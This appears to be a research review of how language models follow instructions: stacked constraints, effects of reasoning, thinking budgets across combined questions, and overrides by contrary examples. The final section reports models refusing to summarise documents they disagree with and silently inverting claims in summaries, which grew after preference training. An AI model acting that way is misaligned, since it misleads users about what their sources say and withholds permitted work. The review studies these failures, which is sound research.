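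In two sets of prompts, models met the harder constraint more often than the easier one. For example, when asked to put animals such as a rabbit and a raven in order without using the letter "r", they got the order right in 33% of cases and avoided the letter in 7%. Each set had only three prompts, so this result is tentative.

Instructions can also be hard to follow together without contradicting each other. Elder and colleagues call this a soft conflict, such as when a prompt asks for at least 300 words with no word repeated. They measured it by giving a model two instructions at a time and counting how often it broke at least one. Their conflict score rose from 0.24 for prompts with two instructions to 2.03 for prompts with ten, which they say partly explains why longer lists are harder.

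But the score adds up the pairs that each instruction belongs to, which is one pair in the first case and nine in the second. The average per pair hardly changed, at 0.24 and 0.23. A pair can also fail when its instructions don't conflict. Llama followed 88% of instructions when it had two, so if failures were independent, it would break at least one instruction in about 23% of responses (1 − 0.88²). The score therefore seems to measure mostly how hard each instruction is on its own.

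The evidence is better for some specific conflicts. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on marketing emails, memos and similar texts with up to 20 practical constraints. In most of the models, responses that used the required keywords were more likely to miss a target for easy reading. This is plausible, since product keywords are often long words.

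### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva's main explanation is that constraints fail almost independently, so the all-parts rate is roughly the product of the individual rates. The evidence is the phi coefficient, which measures how strongly two yes-or-no outcomes go together. If constraints A and B succeed with probabilities a and b, and both succeed with probability c, then

φ = (c − ab) / √[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)].

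This measure is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if they always match. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the average was 0.067. The highest values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a sentence-count rule and a rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a word.

The average all-parts rate for eight constraints is only 6.7%, but that is about 70 times what the average per-part rate predicts. Averaging across models with different rates explains only part of this gap. Raising each model's own per-part rate to the eighth power and then averaging the results gives 1.5%, mostly because of GPT-5.5, whose predicted rate is 17%.

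Averaging over constraints of different difficulty does not explain the rest. Suppose half of the 36 types always succeed and half always fail, so the average rate is 50%. The chance that two different types drawn at random both succeed is 18/36 × 17/35, or 24.3%, slightly less than the 25% obtained by squaring the average. Differences in difficulty raise the all-parts rate only if easy constraints tend to appear in the same prompts. The filter for impossible combinations might cause some of this grouping, since it rejects about 82% of random sets of eight.

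Small correlations matter more for eight constraints than for two. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, a standard model for correlated successes (the beta-binomial) would raise the prediction from 1.5% to about 2.7%, which is still only half the actual rate.

The surplus also appears within single models. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 had a per-part rate of 85.8%, so its all-parts rate would be 40% if failures were independent. The actual rate was at least 50%, because it first fell below half at seven constraints. For Claude 4.7 Opus with five constraints, the all-parts rate would be 33% under independence, but it was also at least 50%. Failures in these models therefore clustered in some answers and left others entirely correct.

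Weak correlations also don't rule out interference between constraints. If a ban on the letter "e" makes it harder to write exactly three paragraphs, the success rate for paragraphs will fall, but the two failures may still be uncorrelated among answers that had to meet both constraints. The phi coefficient measures whether failures coincide, so the effect of the added constraints has to be measured by the fall in the per-part rate, from 72% to 29%. As in Harada and colleagues' comparison of instructions alone and together, multiplying the lowered rates describes the decline but does not explain why the rates themselves fall.

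### When the whole answer fails

Some failures clustered mainly because of missing answer tags rather than the constraints themselves. Vasileva asked models to put their answer between two tags. If the tags were missing, the scoring program checked the whole response, including any reasoning. A model that discussed the forbidden letter or drafted several versions could then fail many constraints at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%.

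Limits on output length caused similar failures. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it writes an answer. Claude 4.7 Opus had 16,384 and ranked second of the 15 models, up from tenth with the smaller limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro also improved in a later trial with a larger limit, falling below half at five constraints instead of three. The published constraint limits therefore reflect the test's settings as well as the models' abilities, and the ranking does not fairly compare Claude 4.7 Opus with models that had a quarter of its token limit.

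DeepSeek's overall per-part and all-parts rates were both 22.4%. For the two rates to be equal at a given number of constraints, each answer must either pass every part or fail every part. Vasileva attributes the equality to missing tags, which made all parts of an answer fail together.

But these overall rates weight the prompts differently. The per-part rate counts every constraint once, so a prompt with twelve constraints has twelve times the weight of a prompt with one. The all-parts rate counts every prompt once. Suppose a model passes a prompt with one constraint and then satisfies one of three constraints in another. Both rates are 1/2, even though the second answer met one of its constraints. DeepSeek did much better on prompts with few constraints, so the weighting partly explains why its two rates are equal.

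A similar problem affects Vasileva's finding that models beat the independence prediction by 26 points with a single constraint. Independence is irrelevant when there is only one constraint, so a sound prediction would equal the actual success rate. The prediction apparently used each constraint's average success rate over prompts of all lengths, which is far below its rate when it is the only constraint. The 26-point gap therefore mostly reflects how much harder the longer prompts were.

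### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva tried three ways to postpone the collapse, each on three models. The first was an instruction to plan before writing. A control group had the same token limit but no such instruction. With eight constraints, the fitted per-part rate was about 64% in both groups. Two of the models always produced a plan, so failure to follow the new instruction cannot fully explain the lack of improvement.

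The second gave the model its own answer to check and revise. This raised the all-parts rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not help Claude 4.7 Opus. DeepSeek had the most failures to correct, and some may have been missing tags or unfinished answers, which are easier to repair than a wrong word count.

The third generated five answers and counted a prompt as passed if any of them satisfied every constraint. In practice, this requires a reliable checker to pick out the right answer. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

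1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A 30% success rate would then rise to 83% with five attempts, a gain of 53 points. The gains for GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick were 22 to 24 points at best, less than half the 51 to 54 the formula predicted. The five answers were almost always different, but each model tended to fail on the same prompts across attempts.

This fits the clustering described above. The formula assumes that all prompts are equally hard. Retries help only with prompts that the model sometimes gets right, so if a model always succeeds on 30% of prompts and always fails on the rest, five attempts are no better than one.

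Self-correction and retries let models handle only one or two more constraints before the all-parts rate fell below half. Vasileva concludes that the main way forward is to make models more reliable on each constraint. That is sensible for wrong word counts, but some whole-answer failures can be fixed just by raising the token limit or extracting the answer more reliably.

### Does the order of the constraints matter?

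Vasileva shuffled the constraints in each prompt and found almost no relation between a constraint's position and whether models followed it. Purpura and colleagues report clear position effects that differed between models. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral did better on later ones.

Part of the preference for early constraints could be an artefact of how Purpura and colleagues averaged their results. They averaged each position over all prompts long enough to include it, so the first position includes short, easy lists, while the twentieth includes only lists of 20. Nearly all the models they tested did worse with more than 15 constraints. A model that followed early and late constraints equally well could therefore still appear to favour the early ones. The averaging can't explain the opposite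 pattern in Claude and Gemini.

Vasileva avoided the problem by comparing positions only among prompts of equal length. But the figures combine 15 models, so if some follow early constraints better and others follow late ones better, the effects could cancel out. The lists were also shorter than those used by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who found a bias towards earlier instructions. Kutomanov reports that this bias was strongest at about 150 to 200 instructions. Position probably matters for some models and for long lists, but there is no general rule about where to put an important constraint.

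### Newer models

IFBench, a 2025 successor to IFEval with 58 less familiar constraints, gives a rough picture of how well models from 2026 follow constraints. Ai2, the research institute that created it, reported 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and between 54.3% and 58.6% for the leading Claude models of the time. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%. IFBench prompts have at most two constraints, so these scores are weak evidence of how models handle long lists. Xu and colleagues combined up to three IFBench constraints in one conversation, and most models' success rates fell to about a third of what they were with one.

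Real instructions for AI agents are longer still. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025) contain about 12 constraints and 1,700 words on average. According to Kutomanov, the best model tested followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) includes some more recent models and separates the number of constraints from the amount of text each one covers, which other tests combine. In some tasks, models wrote a document from an outline, and each constraint applied to one section. In others, they had no outline, and every constraint applied to the whole document. The scores below are weighted averages over constraints, where 1 is perfect.

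| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models did much better when constraints applied to individual sections than when they applied to the whole document, even though the section tasks had up to 80 constraints and the whole-document tasks had far fewer. Adding constraints to other sections barely affected how well the models handled a given section. For these models, the number of constraints on the same piece of text seems to matter more than the total number.

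However, GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on whole documents, so those scores may partly reflect something other than ability, such as the length of the document each model wrote. A judge model also checked many of the constraints, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.73.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored near the top on this test but near the bottom on Vasileva's, which is further reason to doubt that its low score there came mainly from an inability to handle several constraints. Even the best scores here allow frequent failures. A model with an independent 96% chance of satisfying each of 40 constraints would produce a fully correct document in only about 20% of attempts.

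## How thinking affects the following of instructions

Two studies in 2025 found that reasoning before answering often led models to break simple rules about form. One would expect written reasoning to help, since it extends what a model can compute and lets the model list its constraints, write a draft, count the sentences and correct them. Newer evidence is more mixed, and shows a different problem when one prompt contains many tasks.

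### Reasoning step by step about simple rules

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, ran the same models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. When they reasoned, nearly all the models satisfied fewer IFEval constraints, and all did worse on ComplexBench, whose requests combine constraints through chains, choices and nesting. The table gives the share of IFEval constraints that some of the models satisfied, and its last two columns show the two most successful remedies.

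| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, then self-review | Classifier decides whether to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 65.1% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 88.3% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
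| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 55.6% | 55.1% |

The loss was large for Llama 3 8B but negligible for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's built-in thinking mode also scored 90.2%. A 0.4-point difference on a test of this size could easily be due to chance.

Li, Yu and colleagues then read more than 1,500 examples to see what reasoning had changed. Reasoning sometimes helped with layout and required words. For example, when a user asked for a company name in double angle brackets and wanted the request repeated first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated it only when it reasoned. In other cases, a model that reasoned focused on content and neglected a mechanical rule, or broke one by adding something helpful, such as a comment after a required closing phrase.

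They suspected that reasoning draws attention away from the constraints. To test this, they marked the words of the prompt that state each constraint and measured how much attention the model paid to them while writing its answer. If a(t, j) is the attention weight from answer token t to prompt token j in one layer, averaged over the heads, then

constraint attention = the mean of a(t, j) over all answer tokens t and constraint tokens j.

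This value was usually lower after reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell further when reasoning worsened the answer than when reasoning improved it.

Some of this fall occurs because attention weights add up to 1 over all the text a model can read, so each word's share tends to shrink as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 200-token prompt and then added 600 tokens of reasoning, every prompt token would lose three quarters of its share. The measure also doesn't count attention to constraints the model has restated in its reasoning. The difference between better and worse answers is more informative, but it is a correlation in a very small model.

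Of the four remedies tested, solved examples in the prompt did worst, cutting Llama 3.1 70B's score from 77.3% to 44.5%. Letting the model decide whether to reason brought small gains on IFEval. Self-review helped most of the stronger models on IFEval but usually lowered scores on ComplexBench. A separately trained classifier that decided when to reason was the most consistent remedy. But 10 of the 13 models listed for IFEval scored higher with no reasoning at all than with the classifier. For those 10, the classifier mostly recovered points that reasoning had lost.

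### Maths problems with rules attached

IFEval requests rarely need much reasoning, so models follow them almost as well with reasoning switched off. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests tasks that do need it. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 maths problems, from grade-school exercises to competition questions, each with one to three verifiable constraints, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, satisfied all the constraints on 50.7% of the problems. Adding the constraints also reduced the share of problems it solved from 71.4% to 64.3%. For a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, that share fell from 59.8% to 36.4%.

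The paper concludes that reasoning ability and obedience trade off against each other. One argument is that models rarely solved a problem and followed its constraints in the same answer, and more often managed only one of the two. But low success rates produce this pattern even without a trade-off. The Llama model solved 36.4% of the constrained problems and obeyed all the constraints on 22.1%. If the two were independent, it would do both on about 8% of problems, solve without obeying on 28%, and obey without solving on 14%.

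Among the 23 models, those that were better at math were usually also better at following constraints. Qwen3-14B was near the top in both skills, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was near the bottom.

The training experiments are better evidence because they compare versions of one model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on long reasoning raised its average maths score from 13.6% to 23.1%, but halved its all-parts rate for constraints, from 16.0% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning on maths raised the score to 28.4% and lowered the all-parts rate to 10.5%. Adding a small reward for using the required reasoning format recovered most of that loss, bringing the all-parts rate to 14.5%. This suggests that the loss came partly from what the training rewarded, and that better reasoning does not always require such a loss. In the maths-specialised versions of Qwen2.5, which followed few constraints to begin with, the changes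 were only a point or two.

### Does longer thinking do more harm?

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and how well models followed instructions, but Fu and colleagues (2025) found that compliance fell as chains of thought grew longer. The lack of correlation does not fit easily with Li, Yu and colleagues' attention account, since longer reasoning should dilute attention more.

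Difficulty could explain part of that decline. Models tend to write more on hard problems, and in MathIF they also followed constraints less often on them. To control the length directly, Fu and colleagues added "Wait" each time a 1.5-billion-parameter model was about to stop reasoning. On the grade-school problems, its per-part rate fell steadily as they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight. They also trained the same model with different response-length limits. As the limit rose from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the share of problems on which the model obeyed every constraint fell from 19.1% to 14.3%, while its maths score rose from 28.7% to 39.8%.

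Longer reasoning can therefore cause harm, at least in one small model that was made to continue past the point where it would have stopped. The effect may differ when the task requires long reasoning. The proposed cause is that longer reasoning puts more text between the constraint and the answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's all-parts rate rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

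### The same weights with thinking on and off

Many newer models let users turn thinking off. Comparing the same model with thinking on and off is cleaner than comparing two separately trained models. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, made this comparison on IFEval, and Xu and colleagues did so on their harder conversations. Users cannot turn off reasoning in GPT-OSS 120B, so its two figures are for low and high effort. All figures are all-parts rates.

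| Model | Test | Off or low | On or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | IFEval | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | IFEval | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Hunyuan 4B | IFEval | 61.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | ComplexIF | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | ComplexIF | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | ComplexIF | 12.7% | 23.1% |

Thinking changes IFEval scores only slightly because gains on some prompts largely offset losses on others. In the Qwen3 models, thinking changed the outcome for 10% to 20% of prompts. With the 14-billion-weight model, 4.8% of prompts went from fail to pass and 5.4% from pass to fail. Any small alteration to the prompt would presumably also change some outcomes, so not every switch is due to thinking.

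Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints by how the Qwen3 models had responded. Thinking helped with constraints that need planning or counting, such as a word count or a minimum number of highlighted sections. It hurt constraints on exact form, such as all lowercase or no commas, where one slip is enough to fail. The pattern in Qwen3 is partly circular, because the results determined the groups. But the same pattern appeared in four Hunyuan models, where thinking raised success on the planning group by 11 to 20 points and lowered it on the exact-form group by 5 to 10.

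Longer answers explain much of the harm from thinking. Thinking sometimes made the final answer longer, which gives a model more chances to break a rule such as a ban on commas. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss on exact-form constraints was about 2 points instead of 8.5. This comparison excludes the cases in which thinking changed the length most, so it may understate the remaining loss.

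The trade-off of 2025 therefore does not hold as a general rule in 2026 models. Counting and checking help with the constraints in Xu and colleagues' test, such as placing a keyword at an exact word position, which may be why thinking helped so much. Thinking also raised the average Qwen3.5 response from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. It can still do harm on easy tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on letters and strings, thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on character-level tasks.

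### Ten solved problems in one prompt

A prompt with several tasks also raises the question of how a model divides its thinking among them. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) joined unrelated questions from the same dataset without changing their wording, and asked for all the answers at once. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked alone. A question that a model answers correctly 80% of the time would still pass this filter about half the time, so they measured each model's baseline accuracy in separate runs.

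Accuracy still fell when the questions shared a prompt. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points on GPQA-Diamond with ten questions in one prompt, and several smaller models lost more. Nearly all responses stayed well within the length limit. There was no such loss on simple factual questions or yes-or-no commonsense questions, which need little reasoning.

To see how the thinking was divided, they labelled the questions Q01, Q02 and so on, and told the models to name the label whenever they turned to a question. If Tᵢ(k) is the number of thinking tokens spent on question i in a prompt with k questions, then approximately

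Tᵢ(k) / Tᵢ(1) = kᵐ.

The exponent m had a median of −0.54 across seven open-weight models and several datasets. At that median, each of ten questions gets 10^(−0.54), or about 29%, of its usual thinking. The exponent ranged from −0.88 to −0.04, and the median for Qwen3.8 27B, the newest of the seven models, was only −0.15.

| Questions in the prompt | Thinking per question, m = −0.54 | Total, compared with one question | Thinking per question, m = −0.15 |
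|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.7 times | 85% |
| 6 | 38% | 2.3 times | 76% |
| 10 | 29% | 2.9 times | 71% |
| 20 | 20% | 4.0 times | 64% |

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues call this an implicit thinking budget because nobody had told the models to save tokens. As questions are added, the models think more in total but less about each question, so the budget is not a fixed total, which would require m = −1. Reasoning models similarly cut their effort on large puzzles while they still had tokens left.

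Questions with long and short reasoning lost about the same proportion of it, but the long ones failed much more often. The proposed reason is that a larger share of short reasoning is unnecessary. For example, a model might spend 1,000 tokens on an easy question that needs 200, and 8,000 on a hard one that needs 4,000. If both are cut to 29% of their original length, they get 290 and 2,320 tokens, so only the hard one fails. The paper calls questions like the hard one fragile. Fragility depends on both the question and the model. After correction for measurement noise, the losses on individual questions had a correlation of 0.81 between prompts of different sizes for the same model, but only 0.24 between different models.

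Hard questions might also suffer more from any disturbance, including the presence of other questions. To isolate the effect of length, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues gave models one question at a time and stopped the thinking at the length it had reached in the combined prompt. Accuracy fell even further than in the combined prompt, again mostly on questions that normally took long reasoning. Too little thinking can therefore produce the same pattern, but it may not explain the whole loss, because stopping a model abruptly is harsher than letting it plan shorter reasoning. A more direct test would make models think longer about each question in a combined prompt and see whether accuracy recovers.

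Training can reduce the accuracy a model loses when it shortens its thinking. Versions of OLMo 3 7B from three training stages shortened their thinking at similar rates, but the final version, trained by reinforcement learning, lost much less accuracy for the same reduction.

The evidence for Claude Opus 5 is indirect because the detailed measurements of thinking covered only the open-weight models. With six GPQA-Diamond questions per prompt, the model's output per question fell by 18%, compared with 36% to 81% in the other models. Its 7-point loss with ten questions may have the same cause, but the token counts for six do not suggest a severe shortage of thinking.

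### Grouping questions by fragility

If easy questions get more thinking than they need, combining them can save tokens. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues measured how much accuracy each question lost in prompts of 3, 6, 10 and 20 questions. They then gave each question a maximum group size by choosing the k that maximises

expected change in accuracy + λ × share of tokens saved,

where λ sets how much accuracy a saving is worth. They set λ so that the expected average loss stayed within about half a percentage point. A program then filled the groups without exceeding any question's maximum, which left the most fragile questions alone or in small groups.

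This saved 43% of tokens on average over seven datasets, with no loss of accuracy. The savings ranged from 10% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, to 74% on simple factual questions. The average excludes AIME, where almost every question had to be asked separately. On GPQA-Diamond, Claude Opus 5 used 24% fewer tokens and scored 0.4 points lower.

The method needs repeated trials of every question at every group size, so it is worthwhile only if the same questions come up many times. For new questions, a simple predictor based on their text saved 31% on average, but only 4% to 9% on MATH-500, MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. For Claude, it saved almost nothing and lowered the score by 2 points.

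### A shared budget or separate failures?

A shared budget seems to conflict with Vasileva's finding that constraints fail almost independently. Like Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, Vasileva finds that models do worse on each part of a task as parts are added. But Vasileva sees failures accumulating with little interference between constraints, while Li and colleagues say that independent errors can't fully explain the drop in performance they found.

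The budget study and Vasileva's correlations conflict partly because they use different meanings of independence. The study measures how far accuracy drops in a combined prompt, while the correlations show only whether failures coincide after any such drop. If the budget depended only on the number of parts, it would lower every success rate without making failures coincide.

Failures on different parts of a task would coincide more often than chance if the amount of thinking varied from one answer to the next. Suppose a model thinks at length in half its answers, getting each part right 90% of the time, and briefly in the other half, getting each part right 50% of the time. Each part then succeeds 70% of the time overall, but two parts both succeed 53% of the time instead of 49%, a correlation of 0.19. The average correlation in Vasileva's data was 0.067, so variation on this scale cannot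 have been typical there. The budget study does not include this correlation for its questions.

The tasks also differ in that separate questions each need their own reasoning, while a single draft can satisfy several constraints on one text. With only one to three constraints, neither Xu and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues saw the per-part rate fall as constraints were added, although performance on separate questions already dropped in groups of three.

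A thinking budget cannot explain all of the decline with longer lists of constraints. Llama 3.1 405B has no thinking mode, yet its per-part rate in Vasileva's test also fell as constraints were added. If constraints failed mainly for lack of thinking, answers with longer thinking should satisfy them more often. But Senthil Kumar found only weak correlations between thinking length and constraint satisfaction in Qwen3, at 0.18 for exact-form constraints and −0.10 for planning constraints, the group that thinking had helped.

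## Instructions that lose to examples, to the model's own views or to distance

A model that spreads its thinking over ten questions may get some wrong because it no longer works through every step. Other failures are overrides, in which the instruction is easy and the model follows it in other circumstances, but something else determines the output.

A researcher can test whether a model is unable to follow an instruction or is giving way to a competing pressure by removing the pressure without changing the instruction. The pressure may be a series of contrary examples, a claim that the model has learned to regard as false, or a long stretch of text after the rule. Suppose a model obeys a rule in 40% of conversations. If it still obeys in 40% without the pressure, it probably can't follow the rule reliably. If it obeys in 95%, the pressure accounts for 55 percentage points of the failure.

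The test is harder to apply when the pressure comes from a habit the model learned in training, since nobody can remove that habit for a single prompt. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives small models a familiar task with an unusual instruction that conflicts with the task's normal aim, and they sometimes give the standard correct answer anyway. Those answers show that the models can do the task, but not that they could have followed the unusual instruction. One way around the problem is to keep the instruction and change the material so that the habit and the instruction lead to the same answer.

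### Examples that contradict the instruction

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) test whether models follow a simple instruction when earlier replies in the conversation break it. In one version, a user tells the model to answer "USA" to every question. They then insert several factual questions, each with the reply "EU" already written in the model's turn. When the user asks a new question, the model can obey by writing "USA" or continue the pattern by writing "EU".

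They tested 13 models with between 1 and 50 contrary replies, using 35 sets of questions for each number. Five of the instructions asked for a fixed phrase, and eight others for a full response of a certain kind, such as a translation into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. The table shows how often some of the models obeyed, averaged over all the numbers of contrary replies, and the smallest number tested at which a model obeyed no more than half the time.

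| Model | Fixed phrase: obeyed | Replies to switch | Full response: obeyed | Replies to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | more than 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
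| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Four models had already switched after a single contrary reply to a fixed-phrase instruction. No test used fewer than one, so the only evidence that these four could follow the instruction is that it is easy. Scores on fixed phrases did not correlate significantly with general ability, as measured by GPQA and IFBench, and the two Llama models, which are older than most of the others, did best by a wide margin. Camassa and Shiller have no explanation for this.

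GPT-5.2 stopped following an instruction to give a fixed phrase after one contrary reply, but followed an instruction to write full responses until there were 43. Unlike fixed phrases, full responses depend on the question and vary in wording. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers tested two more instructions on three models. Under one, the models had to answer with one word, "science" or "humanities", depending on the question. Under the other, they had to write a few sentences on a fixed topic, whatever the question. The models followed the one-word instruction about as poorly as the fixed-phrase one, and the fixed-topic instruction at least as well as the one for full responses. Varied wording therefore seems to help models keep following an instruction more than dependence on the question does.

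The proposed explanation is that certain attention heads copy repeated text and dominate when the output is one short phrase. Camassa and Shiller did not look for these heads in their models, but a tendency to copy appears before any training on instructions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave partly trained models solved examples that all had the same answer, then a question with a different answer. On letter counting, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 stayed near 0% throughout pretraining because it kept matching the pattern. The 32-billion-weight version did the actual task more often, though it could suddenly lapse.

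Following the pattern could be reasonable. A user who has let fifty replies of "EU" pass may no longer want "USA", and later text can legitimately change what an instruction means. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) tested this by placing a single sentence after a rule, and found that the effect depends on how the sentence relates to the rule. However, some of Hermes-4's written reasoning counts against this charitable interpretation, because the model worked through the conflict correctly and then wrote the pattern's phrase anyway.

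Even so, reasoning helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with and without it. For fixed phrases, it raised GPT-5.2's rate from 17% to 64% and Hermes-4's from 2% to 68%. (GPT-5.2's rate without reasoning was 10% in the main test, but that difference is much smaller than the gain.) For full responses, it raised GPT-5.2's rate from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4's from 4% to 60%. Hermes-4 still switched eventually, after 31 contrary replies for fixed phrases and 22 for full responses.

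Inserted replies are artificial, but agents face a similar conflict when their own failed actions remain in their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and that explicitly instructing them not to does not reduce the repetition. This is close to self-conditioning, except that here the earlier text overrides an explicit instruction.

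The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when the fixed phrase was true or friendly, such as "I love being helpful", and the contrary replies contained the opposite phrase. When the phrases were swapped, it did so 6% of the time. The swap changes both the instruction and the pattern, so the result doesn't show whether Opus tends to produce the true or friendly phrase or has learned to avoid its opposite. On fixed phrases, six of the 13 models had a gap of at most two percentage points between the two versions, so only some models show this effect.

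### Summaries of claims that a model rejects

A user who asks for a summary of a document wants to know what it says, whether or not it is true. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents to test whether models still report what a source says when it conflicts with what they have learned. Both documents in a pair use the same template and present a claim as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions. The claim in one document agrees with what models have learned, and the claim in the other conflicts with it.

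They sorted the summaries into eight behaviours. The examples below suppose that a document reports a study confirming that seat belts do not reduce deaths.

| Behaviour | Example of a summary |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The study confirmed that seat belts do not reduce deaths. |
| Transparent disclaimer | The same sentence, with a separate note that the claim is false. |
| Hedging | The study alleges that seat belts do not reduce deaths. |
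| Editorial labelling | The study falsely concludes that seat belts do not reduce deaths. |
| Partial summary with a correction | The study looked at seat belts. However, they do save lives. |
| Reframing | This satirical piece imagines that seat belts are useless. |
| Refusal | I can't summarise this document. |
| Silent inversion | The study confirmed that seat belts reduce deaths. |

Only the first two count as faithful. The main measure is then

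gap = share faithful when the claim agrees − share faithful when it conflicts.

The agreeing document keeps the task the same but removes the pressure, so it tests the model's ability. When asked directly for a summary, the models were nearly always faithful to these documents. All 22 model versions in the study did worse on the conflicting documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 points. Larger models usually had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's rose from 7.2 points with 8 billion weights to 26.1 with 70 billion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and summarised about two thirds of the conflicting documents faithfully.

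For political, moral and historical claims on which models have no firm view, at least 86.6% of every model's summaries were faithful. This supports the idea that models override instructions only when a belief leads them to.

A large gap can come from open refusals as well as from silently changed claims. On documents about health, science and social groups that touch on safety training, Claude Sonnet refused 46.6% of the time and silently inverted the claim 1.3% of the time. One version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, inverted the claim 46.9% of the time. Readers can see a refusal, but an inverted summary leaves them believing the opposite of what the study found. Counting open refusals as failures accounts for part of the pattern that led Zahraei and colleagues to conclude that better models are less faithful.

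### Evidence that training is the cause

Some developers publish versions of their open models from each stage of training, which lets researchers see when the gap appears. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. Many then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour whichever of two responses is marked as better.

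| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

The later reinforcement learning stage recovered only part of the loss. DPO also made the departures harder to notice. On the safety-related documents, the share of faithful summaries from Tulu 3 70B fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, and silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Hedged summaries, where a reader can see some doubt, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

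Each version starts from the weights of the one before it, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain these jumps. This is good evidence that preference training widens the gap, but it is less clear which part of that training is responsible. Zahraei and colleagues propose that the training pairs marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse response, and that models generalised this to other claims they disbelieve. But in a controlled training run without the safety data, the gap reached 8.7 points after supervised fine-tuning and DPO added another 11.5, so safety examples can't be the whole cause. Ordinary preferences for true and helpful answers may also teach a model to correct its sources.

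By contrast, preference training helped in the test with contrary examples. Camassa and Shiller compared three training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B, and the preference-training stage, DPO, produced the largest gain in resistance to the pattern in the examples. Preference training may make a model rely more on its learned behavior and less on its input. That would help when the input contains misleading examples but hurt when the model has to report what a document says. This is only a possible connection, because the two studies use different tasks.

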